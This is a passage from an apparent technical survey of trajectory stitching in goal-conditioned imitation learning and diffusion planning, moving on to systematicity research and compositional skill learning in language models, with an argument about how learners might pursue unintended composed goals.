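Manufacturing goals goes a step beyond the hindsight relabelling described earlier. When relabelling treats the depot as the sleeping passenger's goal, he did at least reach the depot. The harbour passenger never reached the museum or intended to, yet the new example presents his choice as the correct way to get there. The choice is correct in this case, but if he had walked to the station through the fish market to buy fish, the method would teach the policy to go through the market on the way to the museum. His reasons are part of the hidden context that the dataset leaves out,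 so the method cannot separate the steps that served the journey from those that served the shopping.

### Deciding which states are the same

Temporal data augmentation also needs a measure of distance to determine which states are close enough to serve as a shared waypoint. Ghugare and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe the states. For the ant, that list includes joint angles as well as position. A version that clustered states by position alone did better still, but only because the researchers knew in advance that position was what mattered.

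Straight-line distance ignores walls. Lei, Zhang and Wang (2025) point out in *MGDA* that two states on opposite sides of a wall can therefore fall into the same cluster, and the method then trains the policy to pursue a goal it can't reach by that route. A value learner should keep the value of such a goal near zero because no reward arrives, but a cloning learner has no such check and treats the manufactured example as correct. In their tests, temporal augmentation worked well in the smallest maze, but in the larger ones it often did worse than a cruder method that swapped goals at random.

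Their own method trains a model to predict the next state from a state and an action. The method accepts a waypoint only if the model predicts that one step from there leads to the original goal. It outperformed both other augmentation methods across the ball mazes, although the gains were small in some of the harder mazes with image input.

Wrongly treating two states as the same can produce odder results than driving into a wall. For example, a delivery robot's distance measure might include its position but not whether it is carrying a parcel. Augmentation could join the first half of an empty run to the second half of a delivery, and the robot would arrive at customers' doors without a parcel. If it did so reliably from many starting points, an observer might suspect a composed objective, since no demonstrator set out to make an empty delivery, but the cause would be that the distance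 measure left out the parcel.

*NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) generates a short sequence of actions to get from one recorded observation to another, instead of treating two states as the same. A separately trained network checks whether those actions would reach the second observation. The system then trains an ordinary imitation policy on the original demonstrations and the accepted sequences. On real two-armed robots, its success rate was 24 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's for folding a sweater and 18 points higher for putting dishes in a rack, with 50 trials per method on each task.

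The system joins two successful recordings only if the bridge saves time. If one run has 100 steps left, another has 60 left, and the bridge between them takes 10, the join saves 30 steps and qualifies. This rule is sensible for removing fumbled grasps, but it could also remove a pause that the demonstrator made for a reason, such as checking that a plate was dry, because it depends only on the number of steps and success.

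### Stitching through the representation

A network can also learn to represent related states similarly, without manufactured goals. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second task to ordinary goal-conditioned cloning. The network turns each state into a list of numbers and must use that list to predict the list for a randomly chosen later state in the same trajectory. States that tend to follow one another end up with similar lists. The policy's representation of the museum is then somewhat like its representation of Central Station, so a policy that can get from the harbour to Central Station is more likely to set off in the right direction for the museum.

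They tested this on the OGBench stitching mazes. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Robot and maze | Plain cloning | With the prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 45 | 58 |
| Ant, large | 3 | 19 |
| Humanoid, medium | 29 | 51 |
| Humanoid, large | 6 | 13 |

Plain cloning can therefore do some stitching, at least in medium mazes. The prediction task helped in all four mazes, after the researchers picked the best of four settings for each. Every method they tried failed to reach the distant goals in a still larger maze. HIQL, the method from the previous section that combines values with waypoints, still performs much better, scoring 89% on the medium humanoid maze according to *MSPR*.

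This route to stitching may also blur the distinction between goals, because if the museum and the airport both come to resemble Central Station, they also come to resemble each other. The cloning loss counteracts this, since at Central Station the policy must still tell the two apart to pick the recorded train. If the loss doesn't counteract it enough, a learner told to go to the museum might substitute another goal and competently go to the airport.

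### Asking for the best recorded chance

A different repair gives the policy an extra input, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to the goal. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, first train a network to estimate Q(s, a, g), here the discounted probability of reaching g after taking action a in state s. They then train the policy to produce the recorded action given the state, the goal and this number. The same model also learns to predict the highest Q in the data for a given state and goal, using the loss

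|m − 1(Δ < 0)| Δ²

where Δ is the estimated Q minus the prediction, and 1(Δ < 0) equals 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. With m = 0.9, predicting too low costs nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount, so the prediction moves towards the top of the recorded range. At test time, the model predicts the highest Q for the current state and goal, and the policy picks an action to match.

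Lei and colleagues explain the idea with a five-state example much like the railway. Moving towards the shared state reaches the goal with probability ½, and the alternative with probability 0, so the policy should choose the first. But the ½ is the probability under the averaged policy, which can switch demonstrators on the way. The estimator learns from goals within single trajectories, and no trajectory from that start reaches the goal, so a table of recorded frequencies would give both actions 0. Any stitching must therefore come from the network giving similar estimates to similar states, which the example does not demonstrate.

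The experiments are more persuasive. In the ball and ant mazes that Ghugare and colleagues built to require stitching, the method improved both Decision Transformer and RvS, and it beat random goal swapping and temporal augmentation. On the older D4RL ant mazes, a version that used returns scored a total of 316.4 out of 600, higher than Decision Transformer's 126.3 but lower than implicit Q-learning's 432.0.

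Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *QHyer* why returns are a poor guide here. When the only reward is for reaching the goal, every state on a successful run gets a return of 1 and every state on a failed run gets 0. The same junction in a maze can get both labels, and neither measures how useful the junction is. In one ant maze, returns distinguished better from worse for only 25% of the recorded states and actions, whereas estimated Q-values did so for 92%. *QHyer* replaces returns with Q-values and uses a network that adjusts how much history it retains. It scored a total of 483.4 on the six D4RL ant mazes, compared with 378.0 for implicit Q-learning.

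There are two reasons for caution about that lead. The two papers report different figures for implicit Q-learning, and on one of the large mazes the higher figure, 53.5, beats *QHyer*'s 44.2. More importantly, most test pairs in these mazes already occur in training. Plain RvS, which has no device for stitching, scored 317.0 in the *QHyer* comparison, about the same as the 2025 method, although the set-ups may differ. *QHyer* is clearly a strong offline learner, but its maze scores are weaker evidence of stitching than the 2025 results on the newer mazes.

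### Why studies disagree about scale

Ghugare and colleagues found that neither more data nor more layers helped Decision Transformer, a policy that copies actions. In the box-moving experiments of the previous section, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that larger networks clearly did help, but they enlarged a critic and chose actions directly from its estimates, with no separate policy.

The two studies also used different data. The maze recordings were fixed, and the researchers had deliberately kept the demonstrators apart. The box-moving agents gathered their own experience, and some of them drew half their practice goals from it at random, which directly creates new pairs of state and goal. The scaling test only added one more box, whereas the maze test required a journey between regions that no demonstrator had connected. Neither study tried its learner on the other's task, so the results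 don't contradict each other.

"Scale" can also mean more data or a bigger network, and the argument about missing pairs applies only to data. The *MGDA* experiments varied the amount of data a thousandfold, with and without manufactured goals. The learner was a form of cloning that gives more weight to actions on short routes. The table gives percentage success rates for the smallest and largest datasets.

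| Ball maze | Plain, 100,000 steps | Plain, 100 million | Augmented, 100,000 | Augmented, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.2 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 91.2 |
| Medium | 21.3 | 28.3 | 52.6 | 63.4 |
| Large | 11.3 | 21.3 | 36.7 | 56.1 |

Lei and colleagues write that more data did not improve the plain learner, but their figures show an average gain of about 10 points, which is small for a thousand times as much data. In every maze, the augmented learner did better with the smallest dataset than the plain learner did with the largest.

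In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies on simulated robot demonstrations, using tasks that do not test stitching, and found that a larger dataset from the same source sometimes gave slightly worse results. The effect persisted in networks four times larger, with 540 million parameters. One explanation they offer, still untested, is that an overfitted policy stays close to the nearest recorded segment and so avoids drifting into unfamiliar states. If so, the same tendency could make stitching harder, because a traveller leaving the harbour would follow the nearest recording all the way to the airport instead of switching to one that leads elsewhere.

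## Joining fragments with generated plans

The policies in the previous section choose one action at a time. A planner first generates the whole sequence of states from the start to the goal, then follows it. Many recent planners are diffusion models, the kind of model best known for generating images from text.

To train one, researchers take a recorded trajectory and mix it with random noise:

noisy trajectory = √α × recorded trajectory + √(1 − α) × noise

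As α falls from 1 towards 0, noise replaces more of the recording until almost nothing of it remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy recording and the noise level. To generate a plan, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often in a hundred or more steps. The result looks like a recording but need not match any of them.

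A common way to steer this process is to overwrite the plan's first state with the real start and its last state with the goal at every step, so that the network has to fill in a middle that fits both. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, then takes the robot's current state and the next planned one and outputs an action that should lead from one to the other. This procedure doesn't need a reward or a value.

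### A long plan made of short ones

A planner trained only on short recordings has never seen a long plan. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, deal with this by generating several short plans together and making them fit. Their system, CompDiffuser, works as follows:

1. In training, the network learns to remove noise from a short chunk of trajectory while it also sees the noisy states where that chunk overlaps the chunks before and after it. For a first chunk it sees the start state in place of an earlier neighbour, and for a last chunk it sees the goal.
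2. To make a plan, the user chooses the number of chunks, K, and the system fills each one with noise.
3. The system goes along the row from the first chunk to the last, removing a little noise from each in view of its neighbours, and then begins again at the first. As one chunk takes shape, it constrains the chunks beside it.
4. Once the noise is gone, the system keeps the candidate plan whose chunks differ least where they overlap, and blends the overlapping states. The earlier chunk has most weight at the beginning of an overlap and the later chunk at the end.

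If τ₁ to τ_K are the chunks, the probability of the whole plan is proportional to a product:

p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) × p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) × … × p(τ_K | τ_{K−1}, goal)

In the railway example, one chunk could run from the harbour to Central Station and the next from there to the museum. Each factor is high because each chunk resembles a recorded trip, even though nobody made the whole journey.

Luo and colleagues compared CompDiffuser with Decision Diffuser, which generates the entire plan in one piece, on the ball mazes that Ghugare and colleagues had built to require stitching. Decision Diffuser succeeded in 30% of attempts in the medium maze and 0% in the small and large mazes, while CompDiffuser succeeded in 100% in all three. In the OGBench stitching mazes, a test can require a journey of up to 30 blocks, far longer than any recorded one. In the largest of these mazes, CompDiffuser brought the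 simulated ant to its goal 65% of the time, compared with 21% for HIQL, the strongest value-based method in the comparison.

The plans are worse than the 65% success rate suggests, because the system makes a new plan whenever the ant strays too far from the old one. With a single plan per attempt, success was 27%. The planner also worked only with the ant's position on the floor. When it had to plan joint angles and velocities too, success with replanning was 28%.

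One of the tests, also an example of intended goal stitching, combines two skills. The recordings show the ant either walking without a ball or dribbling one, and the test requires it to walk to a distant ball and then dribble it to a target. In a later comparison by other researchers, CompDiffuser succeeded in 61% of attempts in an open arena and 17% in a maze.

### Why some planners only replay their recordings

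Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, showed that a planner that generates the plan in one piece can stitch, given a suitable network or enough data. Decision Diffuser's poor results therefore don't reflect a limit of all such planners.

The main test is a maze in which a point travels from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. There are about 705,000 possible routes, and the training set had 316 recordings. A route counted as new if no single recording passed through all of its intersections. All three networks in the table nearly always reached the far corner, but the two standard designs did so almost entirely by replaying recorded routes.

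| Network | Share of routes that were new | Recordings needed before new routes became common |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard convolutional network | 0% | about 5,600 |
| Diffusion transformer | about 2% | about 560 |
| Eq-Net, Clark and Shkurti's design | about 80% | about 56 |

Unlike the others, Eq-Net has a local receptive field and is shift equivariant. The first property means that it uses only nearby states in the plan to clean up each state. The second means that it processes a fragment the same way wherever the fragment occurs in the plan. A network without these properties can learn to pair a turn at the third junction with a particular turn at the tenth simply because the two occurred together in a recording.

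To separate the effects of locality and shift equivariance, Clark and Shkurti used a smaller maze with about 200 recordings and asked for journeys between points that no recording connected. The plain U-Net never succeeded. Shifting the recordings in time during training, which makes the U-Net approximately shift equivariant, raised success to 0.44%. A version of Eq-Net that was local but received each state's position in the plan reached 13%, and the full Eq-Net reached about 84%. The two properties evidently work together, since neither did much alone. Clark and Shkurti conclude that locality matters more. This is plausible, but the comparison also involves two different networks and an imperfect substitute for equivariance. On a real robot arm with only three recordings, Eq-Net completed an unrecorded move of a block in 77% of trials, while neither standard network completed it in any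 trial.

Replanning can produce much the same effect with an ordinary network. A system that plans a few steps, acts and plans again cannot base its next move on something far back in the trajectory, because that part is no longer in its input. On block-moving tasks, a short-horizon planner of this kind and CompDiffuser both combined recordings about as well as Eq-Net did, but in the maze CompDiffuser's joins often steered the point into obstacles. That result may slightly understate what CompDiffuser can do, because Clark and Shkurti updated all its chunks in parallel, which Luo and colleagues had already found worse for long plans than updating them one after another.

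More data helped every network and made its predictions depend more on nearby states. Extra data had not helped Decision Transformer, probably because its recordings all came from the same separated regions. Clark and Shkurti's recordings came from random choices at each junction, so a larger set gives better evidence that one turn does not determine the next. The improvement in the maze can't be explained simply by coverage of the possible routes, because 5,600 recordings are still less than 1% of them.

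Image models provide more direct evidence that locality is a cause. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2026) studies models that must draw more objects than any training image contained. The models that succeeded had local dependencies, and forcing these dependencies on a model that had failed made it succeed.

Locality also has drawbacks. When Clark and Shkurti used smaller filters to make Eq-Net more local, the share of new routes rose from 51% to 97%, but the share of completed routes fell slightly, from 99.1% to 96.5%. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a person interfered while a robot was moving a piece of fruit. With a short memory, the robot recovered by combining recordings but forgot which task it had started. With its full history, it stuck too closely to the recordings. It could both recover and remember its task only when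 the researchers mixed predictions made with different lengths of memory.

### Averaging two good routes into a bad one

Chunks can each be plausible and still fit together badly. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, at positions −1 and +1. If one chunk goes left and the next goes right, averaging them where they overlap gives 0, which is inside the obstacle. If the later chunk overwrites the earlier one instead, the plan jumps suddenly from one side to the other.

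Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, trace this to a mathematical flaw in how the chunks are joined. Each denoising step is supposed to make the plan more probable, as if climbing a hill whose height is the probability of the whole plan. In CompDiffuser, moving a state at the edge of a chunk changes the network's prediction for the states inside, and so changes how the step moves them. The states inside have no matching influence on the edge, because the neighbouring chunk sets it. These influences would have to match if the steps followed the slope of a single hill, so no probability for the whole plan has a slope that the joined steps follow.

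Their remedy defines the hill first. Leaving out some weights, they give every plan x an energy:

E(x) = Σ_k ‖x_k − μ_k(edges of chunk k)‖² / 2σ²

Here x_k is the current version of chunk k, μ_k is the network's prediction for that chunk given its edges, and σ is the noise level. The system adjusts the plan to lower its energy. This pulls the inside of each chunk towards the prediction, as before, but also shifts the edges so that the prediction and the inside agree better.

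In Sun and colleagues' own runs, the correction raised success from 77% to 84% for a point in the largest maze and from 72% to 82% for the ant. The gain for the ant is less certain because scores varied by 9 and 6 points between runs. The finished system still uses CompDiffuser's steps and adds the energy as a correction, so the process as a whole does not optimise a single function either. Sun and colleagues say they do not assume that a low-energy plan will succeed at the task.

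In *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that between 15% and 60% of CompDiffuser's plans avoided passing through walls across five tasks in the largest ant maze. Longer plans fail more often. If nine chunks each chose between two routes at random, all nine would pick the same route only once in 256 attempts. Real chunks influence one another, so the success rate falls more slowly with length, but Lee and colleagues still found a sharp drop.

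They correct this by adding some noise to a plan and having the network remove it. A plausible plan comes back almost unchanged, whereas a plan halfway between two routes is pulled towards one of them. The system steers towards plans that change little in this process and whose chunks agree where they meet. In the largest mazes, the success rate rose from 69% to 100% for the point and from 67% to 89% for the ant.

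If a plan runs through a wall, the robot bumps into the wall or gets stuck. This is a simple failure, and it gives no reason to suspect that the robot is pursuing another goal.

### Training on N pairs and testing on the rest

Most of these tests use mazes, where joining two fragments mainly means finding a path. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from robot manipulation tasks. Each scene has N starting arrangements and N goal arrangements, which makes N² possible tasks. The training data contain 300 demonstrations of each of N tasks, and the other N² − N tasks appear only in the test. The four scenes together have 18 demonstrated tasks and 82 new ones, such as fetching a brush from a drawer or pushing a cube with a tool.

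The planner works with camera images, so a plan is a short video of the task. Like CompDiffuser, it joins overlapping chunks, but it makes neighbouring chunks match by comparing the network's current estimates of the finished images. Comparing the noisy images is less reliable because the noise disturbs the relationship between neighbouring chunks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Demonstrated pairs | New pairs |
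|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned diffusion policy, which chooses short sequences of actions | 56 | 15 |
| CompDiffuser | 17 | 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues' planner | 59 | 54 |

Both planners did almost as well on new pairs as on demonstrated ones, though CompDiffuser did badly on both. They would score about equally under the earlier definition of combinatorial generalisation, which is based only on the gap between new and demonstrated pairs. A method that averages noise estimates at the joins produced blurry images and scored close to 0% throughout. On a real robot arm, the new planner succeeded in 10 and 8 out of 10 attempts at two new tasks, and in 9 and 7 out of 10 at two demonstrated ones.

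The diffusion policy's fall from 56% to 15% is the most interesting result for the question of goals, but the benchmark results don't explain it. An attempt counts as a success if the objects end up close enough to their targets, so the success rate can't distinguish a policy that pursued a different goal from one that simply failed to reach the assigned goal, as in the box-moving task. Recording where the objects went would help distinguish the two, and the benchmark already includes the pairs needed for that test.

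### What the stated goal leaves open

In CompDiffuser's formula, the start appears only in the first factor and the goal only in the last. The other factors measure whether a chunk resembles the recordings, given its neighbours. Information about the goal does spread to earlier chunks as they are all generated together, but no factor measures the plan as a whole. A plan made entirely of acceptable chunks could therefore still have an effect that nobody asked for.

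Luo and colleagues' experiments support the first part of this argument, that the goal fixes the end of a plan but constrains the middle only loosely. When they allowed too few chunks for the distance, the plan still began at the start and finished at the goal, but the chunks in between did not join up. In another plan, several chunks moved only two or three blocks each, so the chunk between them had to cover a greater distance than any recording, and it went through walls. Because these pieces were not acceptable themselves, the examples don't show that acceptable pieces can add up to a bad plan.

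Some plans with too many chunks went back and forth along a corridor, using up the spare length before reaching the goal. Each stretch was ordinary movement, but nobody had asked for the pacing. It barely showed in the success rates. A point agent that planned once in the largest maze succeeded 56% of the time with ten chunks and 50% with twelve.

Pacing in a maze wastes time but does no harm. It could do harm elsewhere, though this is an inference. For example, a hospital robot might learn from short recordings of night deliveries, each of which passes a ward of sleeping patients at most once. If its plan is longer than the delivery requires, the robot might pass the ward six times and wake everyone, even though every stretch of the plan looks like a normal delivery.

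This would be a side effect. The pacing depends on the number of chunks, and Luo and colleagues reduce it by using fewer as the robot nears the goal. If the robot were trying to visit the ward, it would keep going there after this change, and it would find another route if someone closed the corridor.

A consistent bias is harder to dismiss. If staff had made most of the recordings near the ward, the planner might favour routes past it from all over the building, because those stretches are the most common in the recordings. An observer could easily conclude that the robot was seeking out the ward. Closing the corridor would also help distinguish this bias from a goal. A planner that merely favours common stretches should switch to whatever common stretches remain, whether or not they lead to the ward.

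Better joins could make unintended side effects happen more reliably. A robot following a badly joined plan often stops at a wall, so it never carries out the rest of the plan, including any part that would have caused a side effect. The corrections by Sun, Lee and their colleagues make plans more coherent and easier to carry out, but they use the recordings as the standard and don't account for which side effects people would mind. A designer can add a term that penalises a particular side effect over the whole plan, such as the number of times the robot passes the ward, but only if someone has anticipated that effect.

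Planners that fix the final state have one advantage over the policies in the previous section. A policy receives the goal as an input and may learn to ignore it, but these planners write the goal into the plan or condition the last chunk on it. Luo and colleagues found that the resulting plans consistently ended at the goal. This makes the planner less likely to produce a competent plan for a different demonstrated goal, although the robot may still fail to follow the plan. Fixing the final state does not prevent a composed objective about the route, because the robot can pursue one and still arrive at the right place. None of these studies tested for such an objective. They measured whether the robot arrived, whether its plan crossed walls and whether its route was new.

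## What research on systematicity says about new combinations of goals

The learners described so far recombine pieces of behaviour, but goals also have parts that can be recombined. Suppose a hospital robot can have the goals of taking medicine to the patients and taking waste to the incinerator. The same parts also form two goals that nobody wants, taking medicine to the incinerator and taking waste to the patients. If any learner that has the first two goals can also form the other two, then giving it the intended goals also makes it able to form unintended ones. Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have debated a similar question about thoughts. They ask whether a mind that can handle some combinations of parts can also handle their rearrangements, a property they call systematicity.

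### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Most later work on systematicity responds to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that pass activation to one another. They defended the older view that thoughts have parts and a grammar, much as sentences do.

They begin with someone who learns a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. Because any page can be learned without the others, this person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. For example, any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John.

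Grammar explains why someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". If English allows any noun phrase on either side of "loves", someone who knows this rule and the phrases "John" and "the girl" can understand four sentences, including "John loves John". If each sentence were a single sign without parts, knowing one would not help with the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought. They argue that nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must share their parts, and the mind must have representations with internal structure. They suspect that most animals are systematic too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

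Productivity, the ability to form an unlimited number of thoughts with limited means, is a stronger property than systematicity. A critic can deny that people have it, because nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts, and people soon get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Arguing for systematicity doesn't require ignoring these limits, since even a creature with only a few dozen thoughts could have all their rearrangements. Compositionality requires a part to contribute about the same meaning wherever it occurs, as "the girl" does on either side of "loves". The idiom "kicked the bucket" isn't compositional, because knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand it.

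Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic, since it can implement a machine that manipulates symbols. They objected that nothing about networks as such makes systematicity normal, so a theory of the mind as a network doesn't explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

The systematicity argument is about which thoughts a mind can entertain. Someone can think that the girl loves John without believing it or wanting it to be true. This limit matters for goals because a mind that can think of a new goal may not adopt it.

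### Tests with familiar words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with an experiment. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands, such as "jump around right", and a network must translate each one into a sequence of actions. They trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

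| Commands in the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only on its own | about 1% |

Networks did well on the random split, and one reached about 93% after seeing only 4% of the commands. But nearly every phrase in the test commands also occurred in training, so a network could succeed by joining familiar phrases, much as a stitching learner joins familiar journeys. The "jump" test is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. Training included "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations, so a learner with a rule for "twice" should have been able to jump twice. On the length test, telling the best network how long its answer should be raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explains some of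 the failures but not all.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, disputed this interpretation, arguing that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a different kind of training produced systematicity at or above the human level. Each training episode had its own small made-up language, in which phrases made of nonsense words stood for rows of colours. The network saw some translated phrases and had to translate new ones. Researchers call this meta-learning, because over many episodes the network learns how to learn a new language from a few examples.

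Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, re-examined the trained network. Of the 200 validation episodes, 179 used a combination of operations that had already occurred under other names among the 100,000 training episodes, so the network might have memorised the combination and only had to match it to the new names. They also tested it on every question ten times. In the three worst episodes it answered 41%, 52% and 54% correctly. In the worst one it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice", although one of the examples showed the difference.

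Woydt and colleagues' conclusion that neural networks have not yet learned systematic compositional abilities is too broad for their evidence. They selected the worst episodes of one network, which shows that it was not perfectly systematic, but it may still have been highly systematic. The network also had to answer immediately, without checking its guess at the rule against the examples. Woydt and colleagues consider this a major weakness of the set-up, and regard language models that reason at length as an important advance.

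### Language models that learn to combine skills

Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to combine its skills or only makes it use combinations it already had.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess from its name what it did. They taught all 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained copies of the model in different ways using one group of the functions, and tested the copies on combinations of the remaining functions.

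| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two functions also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. The test functions had never been combined in training, so the model must have learned something about combining in general. The ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. After training on a mix of single and combined string functions, a model that already had the basic Countdown skills improved from about 17% to 35% on three-number puzzles. A model without those skills failed completely.

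*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a different result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model solved arithmetic problems using the numbers 0 to 10, with results wrapping round after 10 and each number replaced by a new symbol. In some problems it had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems, in which later problems used earlier answers. Reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on the longer chains when the worked solutions included chains of two. Without those chains of two, it brought no improvement, although the model had the separate skills.

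Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results but don't resolve it. One plausible explanation is that the two studies began reinforcement learning with problems of different difficulty. Both compared several attempts at the same problem, which provides no information about correctness when every attempt fails. To take hypothetical success rates, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts (the number Yuan and colleagues used). A model that solves it one time in a thousand has less than a 1% chance in 8 attempts (the number Krishnamurthy and colleagues used). Yuan and colleagues began with two-function problems, some of which their model could probably already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three or more, so the worked chains of two may have mattered mainly because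 they led to the first rewards. Starting reinforcement learning on chains of two, without worked examples of them, would test this.

The models may also have differed in what they learned earlier. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, note that a large pretrained model like the one Yuan and colleagues used may already have learned patterns of combination, such as the nested function calls common in computer code. To control for this, they trained a small model from scratch on a made-up system for rewriting strings. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to merge several simplifying steps into one valid step, which let it solve problems that would otherwise have exceeded its output limit. Before reinforcement learning, it solved nothing on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards, it could reliably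 find solutions within 16 attempts.

This worked only if the pretraining data often contained several simplifying steps in a row. A control model saw about as many simplifying steps in total but fewer in succession, and it did not develop the merged steps to the same extent. The model therefore needed some experience of steps in sequence as well as knowledge of the individual steps.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that their models also needed training examples of combined steps that no single step could replace. The models wrote short programs that transform coloured grids. When they had been trained only on one-step programs, reinforcement learning produced no two-step solutions. Adding up to 250 worked two-step examples of this kind raised success to 33.6%. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom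 would not qualify, because a single half-turn gives the same result. In one comparison, success was 18.3% with examples that had no such shortcut and 0.6% with examples that had one.

Practice on separate skills transferred poorly in other tests too. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert and delete items in data structures. Models trained on single operations improved little on sequences of operations, whereas models trained on sequences did well on both. The same difference appeared in a small test that required models to call software tools.

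He and colleagues explain part of the difficulty with a bound on the chance of failing a combined problem:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's average error rate on single operations. C is at least the number of steps in any problem that the model has some chance of solving, and it grows when the situations that arise inside the combined problem are rare in single-operation training. With 20 steps and an error rate of 2%, the bound cannot guarantee a failure rate below 40%. Some apparent failures of systematicity are therefore small errors accumulating in a model that has the right procedure. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly attributed people's trouble with tangled sentences to limited memory rather than ignorance of the grammar.

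All these experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so their failures do not show what the strongest models are unable to do. However, the experiments make it reasonable to assume that a capable learner can recombine at least some of its skills in ways its trainers never demonstrated.

### From having a goal to pursuing it

The worry about goals can now take the form of an argument in five steps.

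1. Goals have parts, such as an action, an object, a destination and a condition.
2. A systematic learner that can represent the intended combination can also represent rearrangements of its parts.
3. Some of these rearrangements are goals that nobody intended and that no demonstration served.
4. If the learner's skills combine as freely as its goals, it can also achieve them.
5. Therefore the learner will sometimes pursue such a goal.

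The first step is true of many tasks given to robots. In CompoSuite, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, the objective can be changed independently of the rest of the task. The benchmark's 256 tasks are all the combinations of four arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, such as pushing an object or placing it on a shelf. Offline learners have managed the training tasks to some extent but have generalised poorly to combinations left out of training, so the second and fourth steps hold only partly for them. The language-model experiments give those steps more support. The third step is hard to deny, since even the hospital robot's two goals can be rearranged in an unwanted way.

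The fifth step does not follow from the others. Steps one to four concern goals that a learner could pursue but may never pursue. A nurse who understands the instruction "give this to Anna, not to Ben" must be able to represent giving it to Ben. Likewise, a robot must be able to represent waste going to the patients before it can follow a rule against it.

The missing premise must be about whatever selects the goal. Suppose the hospital robot can handle four kinds of item and five destinations, giving 20 possible goals, of which four were demonstrated. If it always selects the goal its instruction names, the other 19 do no harm. Now suppose that for one instruction in a hundred it consistently selects a wrong goal, with each of the 19 equally likely. The rate of wrong goals is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the robot could represent only the four demonstrated goals.

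Systematicity changes which wrong goals are possible. A robot limited to the four demonstrated goals could go wrong only by pursuing another of them, a substituted goal. The systematic robot, asked for one of those four, could pursue any of 19 wrong goals, 16 of which were never demonstrated. An undemonstrated goal that it pursued competently would be a composed objective. If each wrong goal were equally likely, 84% of the robot's wrong goals would be undemonstrated. The true share is probably lower, because training on demonstrations should make the demonstrated goals more likely.

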